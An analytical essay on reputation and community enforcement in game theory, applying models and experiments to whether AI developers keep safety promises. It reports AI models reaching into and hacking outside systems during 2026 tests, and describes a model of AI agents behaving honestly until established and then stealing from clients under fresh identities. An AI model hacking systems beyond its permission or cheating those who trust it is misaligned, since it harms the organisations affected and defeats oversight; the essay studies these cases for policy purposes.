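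Ely and Välimäki also found that the parties can avoid these losses when they all have long-run objectives. A government can accept some bad advice to learn whether a developer is honest, but a motorist who needs only one repair has little reason to test a mechanic this way.

Experimental evidence suggests that people resist the temptation to protect their reputation at others' expense more than theory predicts. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether short-run players could see a long-run player's past choices, in a game where reputation could either help or harm the long-run player. Reputation seldom did harm, but it also helped less than theory suggests. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for others, long-run players usually acted on that concern. It is less clear that a company would do the same for its customers, since the people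 who decide what to disclose may never meet those who rely on the disclosure.

### Short memories

*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that a fixed limit on customers' memory does little to stop an unlucky record from driving an honest mechanic out of business. If customers remember many recent visits, one run of bad signals makes them stay away, and later customers treat their absence as a reason to stay away too. If they remember only a few, the mechanic has no reason to do needless tune-ups, but the record is too short to influence anyone's decision. No length of memory in between gives customers useful information without tempting the mechanic into unneeded work. Memories that fade gradually work better. If each customer sees a random sample of past visits in which older ones are less likely to appear, and the fading is fast enough, an honest mechanic does the right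 repair.

When the danger is exploitation, short memories can instead let a player rebuild trust and abuse it repeatedly. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) in which customers see only a fixed number of the player's recent encounters. Their trust grows gradually with the time since the player last abused it. Once that abuse has dropped out of view, the player always abuses their trust again, and the cycle repeats forever.

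Memory in these models is measured in encounters, so the same period of time provides less of it when interaction is rare. A public that remembers the last two years of a developer's conduct would remember about 100 tests of a promise if they happened weekly, but only eight if they happened quarterly.

### Building a reputation in order to spend it

Online markets made it easier to profit from a reputation by abusing it. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) pointed out that an internet seller has so many potential customers that it can do well for a time without repeat business, and could build a good name quickly in order to exploit it. A company can also buy a good name. Wolitzky describes a model in which competent new firms buy middling reputations and improve them, while some inept ones buy excellent reputations and deplete them. If an AI developer is sold, its customers might therefore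 want to treat its record with some caution.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that sell services and can drop one identity for another. An agent with a longer and better record attracts more business, which gives it more future income to protect but also more to steal today. A stronger reputation can therefore increase the temptation to cheat.

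Suppose clients entrust a new agent with 100 at its first encounter and 500 at every later one, as long as it stays honest. Each time, the agent can keep a 12% fee or steal the whole amount. Its discount factor is 0.9. An established agent earns a fee of 60 per encounter, so staying honest is worth 60/(1 − 0.9), or 600. Stealing would get it 500, so it would stay honest if it could never come back after stealing.

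If an agent can return under a new name for free, its best plan is to serve one client honestly, rob the next, and start again. This plan is worth about 2,430 to a new agent, compared with 1,000 for robbing every client and 552 for staying honest. The agent behaves well when it is new and steals once it is established, although its motives are the same throughout. Lasting honesty would be the best plan only if a new identity cost at least 441.

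Gatta and colleagues apply their model to blockchain markets, where an agent can build up a public record but can also create a new identity cheaply. One example is ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, with registries for agents' identities and reputations. Everyone can see what an agent has done under its current name, but not necessarily who controls it or what names it used before.

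One remedy is to make agents put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. In the example, a deposit of about 80% of the amount entrusted would keep the agent honest even if new identities were free. But this ties up money, and Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits can make honest business more expensive and may affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

Trust can increase a large AI developer's temptation to cheat in the same way, even if the developer keeps its name. Customers and governments that trust it may give its models access to more sensitive systems and inspect the models less often. A breach of that trust would then benefit the company more and be harder for others to see.

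## How players who were not harmed can punish a defector

A threat to stop cooperating is weak when it comes from a player who seldom meets the defector. Suppose ten developers are paired at random for each encounter. If A cheats B, it will meet B again in only one of every nine encounters on average. If only B punishes A, A loses an average of 50/9, or about 5.6, per encounter, so A will keep its promise only if the discount factor is at least 0.94. With r + h = 0.3, this requires encounters no more than about ten weeks apart.

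If all nine other developers punished A, it would lose 50 every time. A would then need a discount factor of only 0.64 to keep cooperating, the same as for two developers who always deal with each other, even if it never met B again. Economists call punishment by players whom the defector did not harm community enforcement. It works only if those players learn about the breach, or at least feel its effects, and have a reason to act.

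### Punishment without information

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a group can sometimes cooperate even if its members cannot recognise each other and see only their own encounters. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection, and from then on defects against everyone. If A cheats B, B will defect against its next partner, who will defect against its own next partner, and so on. This spread of defection, called contagion, harms players who did nothing wrong, but it eventually leads A's own partners to defect against A, and A may cooperate to avoid that.

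*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) gives Kandori's conditions as formulas. The table applies them to payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100, again with r + h = 0.3.

| Players in the group | Lowest discount factor | Longest gap between encounters | Average encounters until everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.5 years | 1 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 9 months | 2.5 |
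| 10 | 0.87 | 6 months | 4.7 |

Larger groups need more patience because A can keep cheating honest partners until the contagion comes back to it. The number of players who defect can at most double at each encounter, so defection would need at least 20 encounters to spread through a group of a million. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) points out that this time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so group size alone does not make the theory unrealistic.

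The threat must also be credible. B benefits from other people's cooperation, so once A has cheated it, B might prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse. In a group of ten with these payoffs, cooperating once more would gain B at most about 51 in later encounters, whereas defecting gains it at least 90 immediately, so B defects. If defecting gained much less than 90, B might keep cooperating, especially in a large group, where its next partner would probably still be cooperating. Kandori's proof therefore requires the loss from being cheated to be large enough for the size of the group. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16* that in very large groups the loss would have to be implausibly large.

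Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed this requirement by making the punishment milder. After each encounter, a public random signal may trigger an amnesty, and all players go back to cooperating. The group sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player is just indifferent between keeping its promise and starting a contagion. Once a contagion has begun, one more defector changes its course less, so a player who has seen a defection strictly prefers to defect too. In the group of ten, with a discount factor of 0.95, this chance is about 9%. Contagion would then last 11 encounters on average, or nearly two years for players who met every two months.

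### Mistakes and incurable defectors

An amnesty also limits the damage from mistakes. If each of ten players breaks a promise by accident at one encounter in a hundred, there is a one-in-three chance of an accident by the time each has had four encounters. That accident would soon end cooperation for good under Kandori's original rule, but under Ellison's, cooperation resumes after a while. Ellison found that a patient group loses little if mistakes are rare enough.

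This works less well if some players defect every time. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved a theorem about groups in which players cannot recognise each other and each has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. If such a group is large enough, there is almost no cooperation in any equilibrium, however patient the ordinary players are. An ordinary player who always defects only makes the group appear to have one more committed defector. In a large group, this changes other people's behaviour too little to deter the player.

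If players can recognise each other, they can cooperate with some partners and not with others. But Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation still collapses if each pair meets too rarely and players learn little about what happens in other pairs. Players then take so long to find out who is defecting that punishment comes too late to deter it. If partners can talk about everyone else before they deal with each other, this gossip can give them enough information to restore cooperation.

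Contagion also fails to protect customers in a simple trust game. Suppose that one of ten developers has cheated a customer, who then meets one of the ten at random. If the customer believes that the other nine are still honest, it sees a 90% chance that this one will keep its promise. It needs only a 69% chance to trust a developer, so it trusts this one and does not pass the punishment on. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a way around this, which Pei explains. Customers wait to punish until they can believe that cheating has spread widely and that little cooperation is left to preserve. This requires a large community and many encounters, so it offers little help to people who rely on AI developers.

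### What a record has to show

Cooperation becomes much easier if players can see something about a partner's past. Kandori showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. Labels can also expire after a set number of encounters, which keeps enough members in good standing for a good label to be worth having.

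The hard part is deciding which defections should count against a developer. Suppose each developer's record lists only its own breaches, and A cheats B. C then deals with A, sees the breach on A's record, and breaks its promise to A as punishment. C's record now lists a breach too, and when D deals with C, it cannot tell whether C was cheating or punishing.

A mark on C's record leads others to treat it worse. To stop C from cheating honest partners, this penalty must be at least 90. It must also be no more than 110, or C would keep its promise to A to protect its own record, even though it would get −100 instead of 10. A penalty of 100 would work. If keeping a promise to a cheat gave C −70 instead of −100, C would lose only 80 by doing so, and any penalty large enough to stop it from cheating honest partners would also make it cooperate with A.

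Permanent loss of cooperation is a penalty of more than 110 whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.69, so patient players have to soften it. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a 26% chance of clearing all records after each encounter would reduce the penalty to about 100, as long as few players have marks.

Suppose g is the gain from cheating a cooperator and l is the loss from being cheated, on a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Takahashi (2010) proved that if g is less than l, patient players can cooperate at every encounter using records of each player's own actions, and they strictly prefer to follow the rules. If g is greater than l, the only equilibrium with this strict preference is permanent defection. Takahashi also found cooperative equilibria in that case, but they leave players indifferent between their actions. Wolitzky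 reports that Heller and Mohlin (2018) showed these cooperative equilibria are not robust, and confirmed the negative result for g greater than l in a different model.

Mistakes make the condition stricter. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study a population in which each record counts a player's defections, including some that it did not intend. Two players cooperate only if both have fewer than a set number. If the limit is too low, accidents soon use up everyone's allowance. If it is too high, a player with a clean record can cheat several times safely. A suitable limit exists for long-lived players who make few mistakes only if

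g < l/(1 + l).

With the payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100, g is 90/50, or 1.8, and l is 110/50, or 2.2. Takahashi's condition holds, but the stricter one fails because g exceeds l/(1 + l), which is about 0.69. For this simple rule to work, the gain from cheating a cooperator would have to be less than about 34, instead of 90. Even then, no more than about 69% of players could be cooperating at any time. More complicated rules might sustain some cooperation at the original payoffs, but they would lack some of the simple rule's stability.

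The problem largely disappears if each entry also shows what the other side did. The group can then count a breach against a player only if that player's partner kept its promise. When C punishes A, both break their promises, so C's record stays clean. A would face permanent punishment for cheating B, and C would have no reason to spare A. The lowest discount factor is again 0.64, and it no longer matters whether g is less than l. Wolitzky reports that records of both players' actions can support cooperation in a wide range of games, even with a small amount of error.

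Players can also punish a defector by refusing to deal with it. A customer who turns away a dishonest developer breaks no promise, so nobody can mistake the refusal for cheating. Wolitzky explains that when players have this option, even a record of each player's own actions is enough to sustain cooperation. This favours promises to customers over promises between rivals, since a rival's obvious way to retaliate is to break its own promise.

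### Records that say too much or too little

More detailed records can undermine cooperation. In a model by Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), lenders see each borrower's last few transactions. A lender will still lend to someone whose only default is about to drop off the record, because that borrower again has a good reputation to protect. This effectively shortens the record by one transaction. The same argument then applies to the shorter record, and so on until lending breaks down. Lending survives if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted during the period, not when.

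Players may also edit their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that letting players erase entries reverses Takahashi's condition, at least for equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. Cooperation becomes impossible when g is less than l, as it is here, but some cooperation remains possible when g is greater than l. This is a concern for any system in which AI developers report their own breaches.

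Those who see a breach must be willing to report it honestly. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, many sellers waited for the buyer's rating before giving their own, and Wolitzky cites evidence that they used bad ratings to retaliate. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably to prevent this. A government or customer that depends on a developer's models might similarly be reluctant to complain about the developer for fear of losing access.

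Very harsh punishments can also discourage reporting. If one defection ends cooperation permanently, a player who saw it gains nothing by warning the others. Wolitzky describes models in which members tell the truth about each other if the group excludes offenders temporarily, but not if it excludes them permanently.

### The law merchant

Someone has to keep the records, and players need a reason to consult them. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled how merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs might have managed this with a private judge, called the law merchant. In their model, traders never deal with the same partner twice. Each encounter has four steps:

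- Before dealing, each trader can pay the law merchant to find out whether the other has failed to pay damages in an earlier case. Both traders know who has made this check.
- The traders then keep or break their promises.
- A victim who made the check can pay for a hearing, at which the law merchant establishes what happened and may award damages.
- The law merchant cannot force the loser to pay, but it records any refusal.

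Traders keep their promises only when both have made the check and neither has unpaid damages.

Suppose a check costs 5, a hearing costs 10, and the damages for a breach are 100. A trader who cheats gains 90 but owes 100 in damages. The victim is willing to ask for a hearing because it expects to gain 90 after paying for it. The cheat will pay the damages if refusing would cost it more. A trader in good standing earns 60 less the 5 for the check, whereas one who has refused to pay gets only 10, so refusal costs 45 at every later encounter. These losses are together worth at least 100 today if the discount factor is 0.69 or more. With r + h = 0.3, that condition holds even if encounters are almost 15 months apart. The record keeper thus replaces nearly all the deterrence that traders lose by never meeting again.

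The model gives traders a reason to pay for the check by allowing only those who have made it to ask for a hearing. The fee therefore buys protection in the present deal as well as information about the past. Without this rule, each trader might be tempted to save the 5 and leave the checking to others, because the check never turns up anything if all traders are honest. Under the rule, a trader who skipped the check could be cheated without any penalty, and its partner, knowing this, would break its promise. The trader would save 5 but get 10 instead of 60.

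This system needs little publicity, because the law merchant tells traders the one fact they need when they need it, and they do not have to follow each other's affairs. But traders must trust the law merchant to judge cases correctly and refuse bribes, so it has to protect its own reputation.

A public ruling can also help victims act together. Wolitzky describes a model by Hadfield and Weingast (2012) in which a seller deals with two buyers and fears losing both, but not losing just one. Each buyer knows only whether the seller cheated it personally. If an institution collects their complaints and announces a verdict that is accurate enough, both buyers can boycott the seller at the same time.

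### Experiments with strangers

Strangers can cooperate without an institution in the contagion model, but they need one in the law merchant model. Duffy and Ochs report that Ellison saw Kandori's theorem as a reason to doubt that medieval traders needed private judges, but their own experiment suggests that the traders probably did need them.

Duffy and Ochs ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 30 cents and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. In some sessions, students kept the same anonymous partner until the game ended. In others, they got a new partner at random after each round. Most groups had 14 members, and contagion could in theory have supported full cooperation in any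 group of up to 30.

Cooperation rates were similar in the first round, at 48% in fixed pairs and 43% in random pairs, but then diverged. The table shows average cooperation in the groups of 14 whose members knew nothing about each other's past.

| | All rounds | First half of session | Second half of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 54.9% | 46.2% | 63.4% |
| Random pairs | 7.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

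Randomly paired players cooperated no more in groups of six than in groups of 14, although defection would have spread back to the original defector sooner in the smaller groups. Habit also made little difference. Cooperation dropped at once when Duffy and Ochs switched students from fixed to random pairs in the middle of a session, and it rose quickly when they switched others from random to fixed pairs.

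Many students were willing to cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Between half and about four fifths gave a number rather than refusing outright, and the median answer among them was eight. But only 26% of students cooperated in the single game that followed, or about three or four people in a group of 14, well below that median. A developer may likewise be willing to keep a promise if most of its rivals do, but not if only a few do.

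Duffy and Ochs also ran one version that showed students their new partner's last action and another that showed the average payoff in the partner's last game. Cooperation averaged below 20% in both. However, this was a weak test of records because defecting gained 10 cents whatever the other player did, so g equalled l and Takahashi's condition failed. Students who saw only the last action also could not tell whether a defection had been a punishment.

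Other experiments have been more encouraging, though not consistently. Duffy and Ochs describe an experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) in which subjects chose whether to give up money to help a stranger. When helping was expensive, subjects helped much less often if future partners could not see a score based on the subjects' past behavior. Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) found that disclosing parts of a player's history in a prisoner's dilemma greatly affected cooperation at first, but that cooperation declined as players gained experience.

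Camera and Casari (2009) studied anonymous groups of four in long prisoner's dilemmas and found that strangers could sustain cooperation without knowing each other's identities. Some ways of monitoring and punishing defectors increased cooperation further, and subjects generally preferred punishing the offender to relying on contagion. In theory, players also need less patience for contagion to sustain cooperation in a group of four than in one of 14, but the low cooperation in Duffy and Ochs's groups of six suggests that group size does not fully explain the difference in results.

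In another experiment, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) compared a market with feedback about sellers, one without feedback, and one in which the same people traded repeatedly. Feedback made trade substantially more efficient, but not as efficient as when the same people traded repeatedly. A buyer who takes a chance on a seller produces information that mostly benefits other buyers, so buyers take too few chances.

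Duffy, Xie and Lee (2013) had randomly paired strangers play repeated trust games. Trust was hard to sustain when players knew nothing about each other's past. It increased when they could see past choices, and longer histories increased it most. Trust also increased when players could buy this information for a small price, even though most did not. The possibility that a partner will check may therefore be enough to encourage honesty. This differs from the law merchant model, in which honest trade requires everyone to check.

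Field evidence also supports the idea that third parties can enforce a promise. Wolitzky describes a study by Karlan and colleagues (2009) of lending in two shantytowns in Lima. In their model, a borrower who defaults loses the friends who vouched for the loan, so a chain of friends can support only as much lending as its weakest friendship is worth. The survey data supported this prediction, and friends of friends mattered about as much for borrowing as direct friends did.

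### A group of about ten developers

There are only about ten leading AI developers, each knows who the others are, and the press follows their conduct. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately, whereas contagion is a way for large groups to manage with less information. The developers should therefore not have to rely on contagion, and they could probably cooperate more than the randomly paired players in Duffy and Ochs, who cooperated very little.

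AI developers cannot observe each other accurately, and they have no equivalent of the law merchant. Outside organisations publish ratings of their safety practices, but no one has the agreed authority to decide whether a developer has broken its word or had a good reason to. If developer C relaxes its safeguards and says it did so because developer A had already relaxed its own, developer D has to judge whether A did. A record that listed only each company's breaches would make C look as bad as A, even if C was telling the truth. A useful record would have to show the order of events and what each company knew at the time.

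The models also assume that a player can defect against one partner without affecting the rest. But a developer that releases a dangerous AI model to punish A also harms the public and the rivals that kept their promises. Those rivals may then retaliate, so a breach could spread through the whole group in one or two steps. Developers could avoid this by using narrower punishments, such as refusing to share security information with A or excluding it from joint projects.

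Having more rivals who can punish a breach does not necessarily strengthen deterrence either. If A's breach cheats all nine rivals at once, A gains nine times as much and has nine times as much to lose, so it still needs a discount factor of 0.64. Wolitzky traces this point to a 1990 paper by Bernheim and Whinston on companies that compete in several markets. They also showed when additional dealings do help. Suppose the discount factor is only 0.6. Losing cooperation worth 50 per encounter is then equivalent to losing 75 today, which is too little to deter a company from breaking a safety promise for a gain of 90. But if the same two companies have another agreement worth 50 per encounter, which either could break for a gain of 40, they can make each agreement depend on the other. A company that broke both would gain 130 and lose 150, so both companies would keep both agreements.

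Companies that seldom meet over safety may be able to enforce their promises by threatening to withdraw from business they do more often, such as selling each other computing power. This works only if the threat is stronger than it needs to be to prevent cheating in that other business. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* finds that groups enforce cooperation most efficiently in low-stakes relationships, and that they do worse as mistakes become more common or defection more tempting. A promise about automating AI research could combine a very large temptation with conduct that is hard to observe, and the threat of losing a few shared projects would do little to deter a company from breaking it.

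## When observers cannot tell one company from another

A record of broken promises helps only people who can match each breach to a company. Voters, legislators and many customers may remember that an AI company let a model do harm but forget which company it was, or assume that its rivals work in much the same way. The developers then share a collective reputation because observers cannot tell them apart.

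### How a group stays distrusted

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) assumes that customers see each group member's past conduct imperfectly. They therefore judge a member partly by its own record and partly by the group's. Customers who saw all of a member's past conduct would have no use for the group's record, and if they saw none of it, no member would gain by behaving well.

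In Tirole's model, some members never cheat, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who do whatever pays. Each encounter brings a new customer, who gives the member either important or minor work. Suppose important work is worth 60 to the customer if the member keeps its promise and −100 if it cheats, while minor work is worth about 10 either way. The customer then offers important work only if it sees at least a 69% chance of honesty. The member earns 60 from important work and 10 from minor work, plus 30 if it cheats on either. (The usual gain of 90 would rule out honesty here, because a distrusted member can keep cheating on minor work.)

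Suppose also that 10% of members are always honest, 10% always cheat and 80% are opportunists. Each customer has an 80% chance of finding out if a member has ever cheated. The discount factor is 0.9, and newcomers replace 2% of members after each encounter. There are two equilibria:

- **Opportunists are honest.** A customer who knows of no cheating by a member sees a 98% chance that it is honest, and offers important work. Cheating gains an opportunist 30 per encounter but costs it an average of 0.9 × 0.8 × 50, or 36, so it stays honest.
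- **Opportunists cheat.** A customer who knows of no cheating sees only a 34% chance of honesty, because so many cheats escape notice, and offers minor work. A clean record then earns nothing, so opportunists cheat.

Better records can remove the bad equilibrium. If customers had more than about a 97% chance of discovering past cheating, they could trust a clean record even in a group full of cheats. If the chance were below two thirds, opportunists would cheat even in a trusted group.

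A single scandal can move the group from the good equilibrium to the bad one. Suppose cheating pays so well at one encounter that every opportunist does it, and conditions then return to normal. Those who cheated continue to cheat, because their records are already bad and further cheating makes them no worse. Newcomers have clean records, but customers cannot tell them from old members whose cheating went unnoticed. Even if every new opportunist behaved honestly, customers would withhold important work for 14 encounters.

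A newcomer that stayed honest for that long would give up about 231 in present value, and the clean record would be worth at most about 92 to it afterwards. It therefore cheats, as does each later newcomer, and the group remains distrusted long after the original offenders have left. A crackdown that kept opportunists honest for five encounters would not help, because trust would still be nine encounters away. With r + h = 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9 means encounters are about four months apart, so those five encounters would take about 21 months.

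Tirole offers this as an example and does not claim that distrust always spreads faster than it fades. The published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), derives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. The trap also depends on customers not knowing how long a member has had the chance to cheat. The leading AI developers are few and famous, so a well-informed customer would know which of them were new, but a member of the public who thinks only of "AI companies" might not.

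Tirole also considers groups that can expel their members. A car buyer does not know which workers built the car, but the manufacturer can dismiss workers it catches doing poor work. The threat of dismissal works only if the job is worth keeping. A firm with a bad reputation gets a low price for its cars and has less to share with its workers, so they have less to lose. An association of AI developers would have the same problem if it tried to enforce promises by expulsion before membership was worth much.

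### Experiments with anonymous workers

Judging people as a group can also make them behave better. *Group Reputations, Stereotypes, and Cooperation in a Repeated Labor Market* (Healy 2007) uses this idea to explain why anonymous workers in laboratory markets often repay high wages with high effort, even though employers cannot identify them later.

In Healy's model, some workers always reciprocate and others are selfish, and everyone knows which round is the last. If employers think that workers tend to be alike, one worker's poor effort makes them doubt all the others and offer low wages to everyone, including that worker. A selfish worker may therefore imitate one who reciprocates until the last round.

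Healy's conditions give specific thresholds for ten anonymous developers with the payoffs of the original trust game and no discounting. First, customers must initially believe there is at least a 69% chance that a developer is committed to keeping its promises. Second, a single breach must push that belief below 69%. Third, a developer must have at least a 64% chance of meeting a customer at the next encounter, or the loss of future trust will not deter it from breaking a promise.

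The second condition is hard to meet if customers do not generalise from one developer to the others. They then learn from a breach only that one of the ten developers is selfish, which lowers their belief that a given developer is unselfish by a tenth. This is enough only if that belief started between 69% and 76%. If it started at 90%, customers would go on trusting everyone, so a selfish developer could cheat safely. But if one developer's breach also makes customers reduce their estimate for each of the others by about a quarter, any starting belief of 69% or more meets the condition.

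Healy tested the theory in five sessions at the California Institute of Technology, each with six employers and nine workers. Employers offered wages, and workers who accepted one chose an effort from 1 to 10. If everyone were known to be selfish, employers would offer 30 and workers would choose an effort of 1. Most sessions lasted twelve rounds. With payoffs that favoured cooperation, wages before the final round averaged about 69 and effort 4.9. In the final round, 13 of 18 workers chose the minimum effort, which suggests that many had been protecting a reputation.

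Healy also used payoffs under which effort cost workers more and the theory predicted little cooperation. With these payoffs, workers chose the minimum effort 102 times out of 169. In one session, the same people played six rounds with each set of payoffs. They chose the minimum 23 times out of 35 under the harsher payoffs, and 10 times out of 36 after switching to the favourable ones.

The evidence for group reputation is more limited, because workers were anonymous in only one full session and half of another. An earlier version of the study, *Group Reputations and Stereotypes as Contract Enforcement Devices*, gives an average wage of about 66 in rounds 4 to 11 of the full anonymous session, before effort fell to the minimum in the last round. When everyone could see who had done what, wages were higher from round 3 on, and effort was higher in rounds 6 to 10. Individual reputations may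 therefore support more cooperation than a shared one.

Healy assumed that employers generalised from one worker to another, and did not measure whether they did. But he cites an experiment by McEvily and colleagues (2007) in which people distrusted someone whose group had behaved badly, even though they knew the groups were arbitrary.

### Policing others and living off their good name

A shared reputation gives each company a reason to stop the others from misbehaving, but it also spreads the harm from misbehaviour across all of them. Suppose one of ten developers, A, gains 90 from a breach, and each of the ten loses 20 in public trust. The group loses 200 in trust, but A loses only 20 and so has a net gain of 70. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, connects this sharing of harm with free riding, in which companies benefit from others'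 efforts without contributing.

The other nine developers would lose 20 each, or 180 in total, so together they should be willing to spend 50 on preventing the breach. But none of them would spend 50 alone to save 20, and each would prefer the others to pay. A very large company that stood to lose 60 would pay the 50 by itself. If observers could tell the companies apart, a careful developer might gain customers from A's disgrace and would have little reason to prevent the breach.

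A company's share price can fall because of a competitor's mistake. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes research by Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), who found that a drug recall by one company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 competitors by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

### Responsible Care

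The American chemical industry tried to repair its shared reputation after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The association required all its members to join.

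The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how much they should reduce pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known or more polluting than others of their type. Larger and better-known companies had more reputation to protect, while heavy polluters may have wanted the cover of membership.

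Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. The estimated difference was 0.045 a year, on a scale where companies' relative emissions had a standard deviation of 0.8. It was statistically significant in the main comparison but not in a second one that allowed for fixed differences between companies. However, companies that belonged throughout provided little information for the second comparison.

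The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. They also caution that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

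The programme seems to have done more for the industry's reputation than for its conduct. Barnett and King found that the harm an industrial accident did to other chemical companies increased after a major crisis and decreased after the industry created the programme. This is possible because a shared reputation, unlike a fish stock, depends on what people think. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect it by changing those opinions, without solving the underlying problem.

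Third-party certification began only in 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions fell at both member and non-member plants, and that members' emissions did not start to fall faster relative to non-members' once certification began. Member plants still emitted more than other plants. An auditor may be able to confirm that a company follows a code's procedures even if the company pollutes no less than before, so AI developers would need to specify what results an auditor should look for.

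### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had a similar shock in 1979, when an accident at the Three Mile Island plant damaged public confidence in all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards across the industry. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman, who described each operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

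The institute combined confidential peer review with insurance and a government regulator in the background. Operators created it and accepted inspection by competitors because they shared a reputation. Peer review also gave each operator a separate reputation among people who understood the work. Because the results were confidential, the public could not easily tell good plants from bad ones, so the good operators still had a reason to help the others improve.

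Insurance gave operators a financial stake in safety and the regulator could close a plant, and neither pressure depended on reputation. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but stress that it had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care did, and that regulation limited competition among the institute's companies.

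These differences make it hard to say how much of the institute's success was due to reputation. Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, but they compete much harder. If they copied only the confidential reviews, outsiders could not tell whether the reviews were working, and a developer that ignored a bad review might lose only the respect of its peers.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to disclose that their own models had reached outside systems during tests. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists OpenAI's announcement on 21 July about an intrusion at Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed incidents at three organisations on 30 July, Meta disclosed one on 5 August, and Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

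Some of these incidents had a common source. A testing company called Irregular ran the tests in both Meta's and Google's cases. Its spokesperson linked Meta's incident to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Observers therefore had good reason to generalise from one developer to another about the safety of their tests, but less reason to do so about openness. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, whereas Google disclosed its own after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries. If the public treats all developers alike, a company gets little credit for searching more thoroughly or disclosing incidents sooner.

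Critics blamed both individual companies and the industry. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had entered a government health-statistics portal. Others blamed poor security at AI companies in general.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled activity that Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

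One prime minister's complaint and some general criticism cannot show how most lawmakers or the public divided the blame. Changes in trust during the nine days after OpenAI's announcement would be a better test, because the other three developers had not yet disclosed incidents of their own. If trust in all four fell during those days, people were judging the industry as a whole. If it fell only for OpenAI, people could tell the companies apart, and the others had less to fear from a competitor's failure.

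## Who rewards and punishes an AI developer for its conduct

A reputation for safety helps an AI developer only if someone treats the company better because of it. That could be its staff, potential hires, customers, investors, governments or rivals. These groups see different parts of what the company does, and some can respond much faster than others.

### What each audience sees and can withhold

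| Audience | What it sees | What it can withhold | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal work and discussions | Labour, silence | Days or weeks |
| Recruits | Published policies, what current staff tell them | Acceptance of a job offer | Weeks or months |
| Customers | How the product behaves, press reports | Their business | At once, or when a contract ends |
| Investors | Accounts, and what the company chooses to tell them | New money | At once if they can sell shares, otherwise at the next funding round |
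| Governments | Required reports, public incidents | Contracts, permits, light regulation | Months for a contract, years for a law |
| Rivals | Released products, news from people who change jobs | Joint projects, their own restraint | Weeks or months |

The delays are rough guesses, but deterrence depends heavily on them. Suppose a developer gains 90 once from a breach, then loses 50 a year from the day an audience begins to respond. With r + h = 0.3, the present value of that loss is about 167 if the response begins at once, 123 if it begins after one year and 68 after three. The response deters the breach only if it begins within about two years. If the audience has only a 50% chance of noticing the breach, the expected loss from even an immediate response is about 83, which is too little to deter it.

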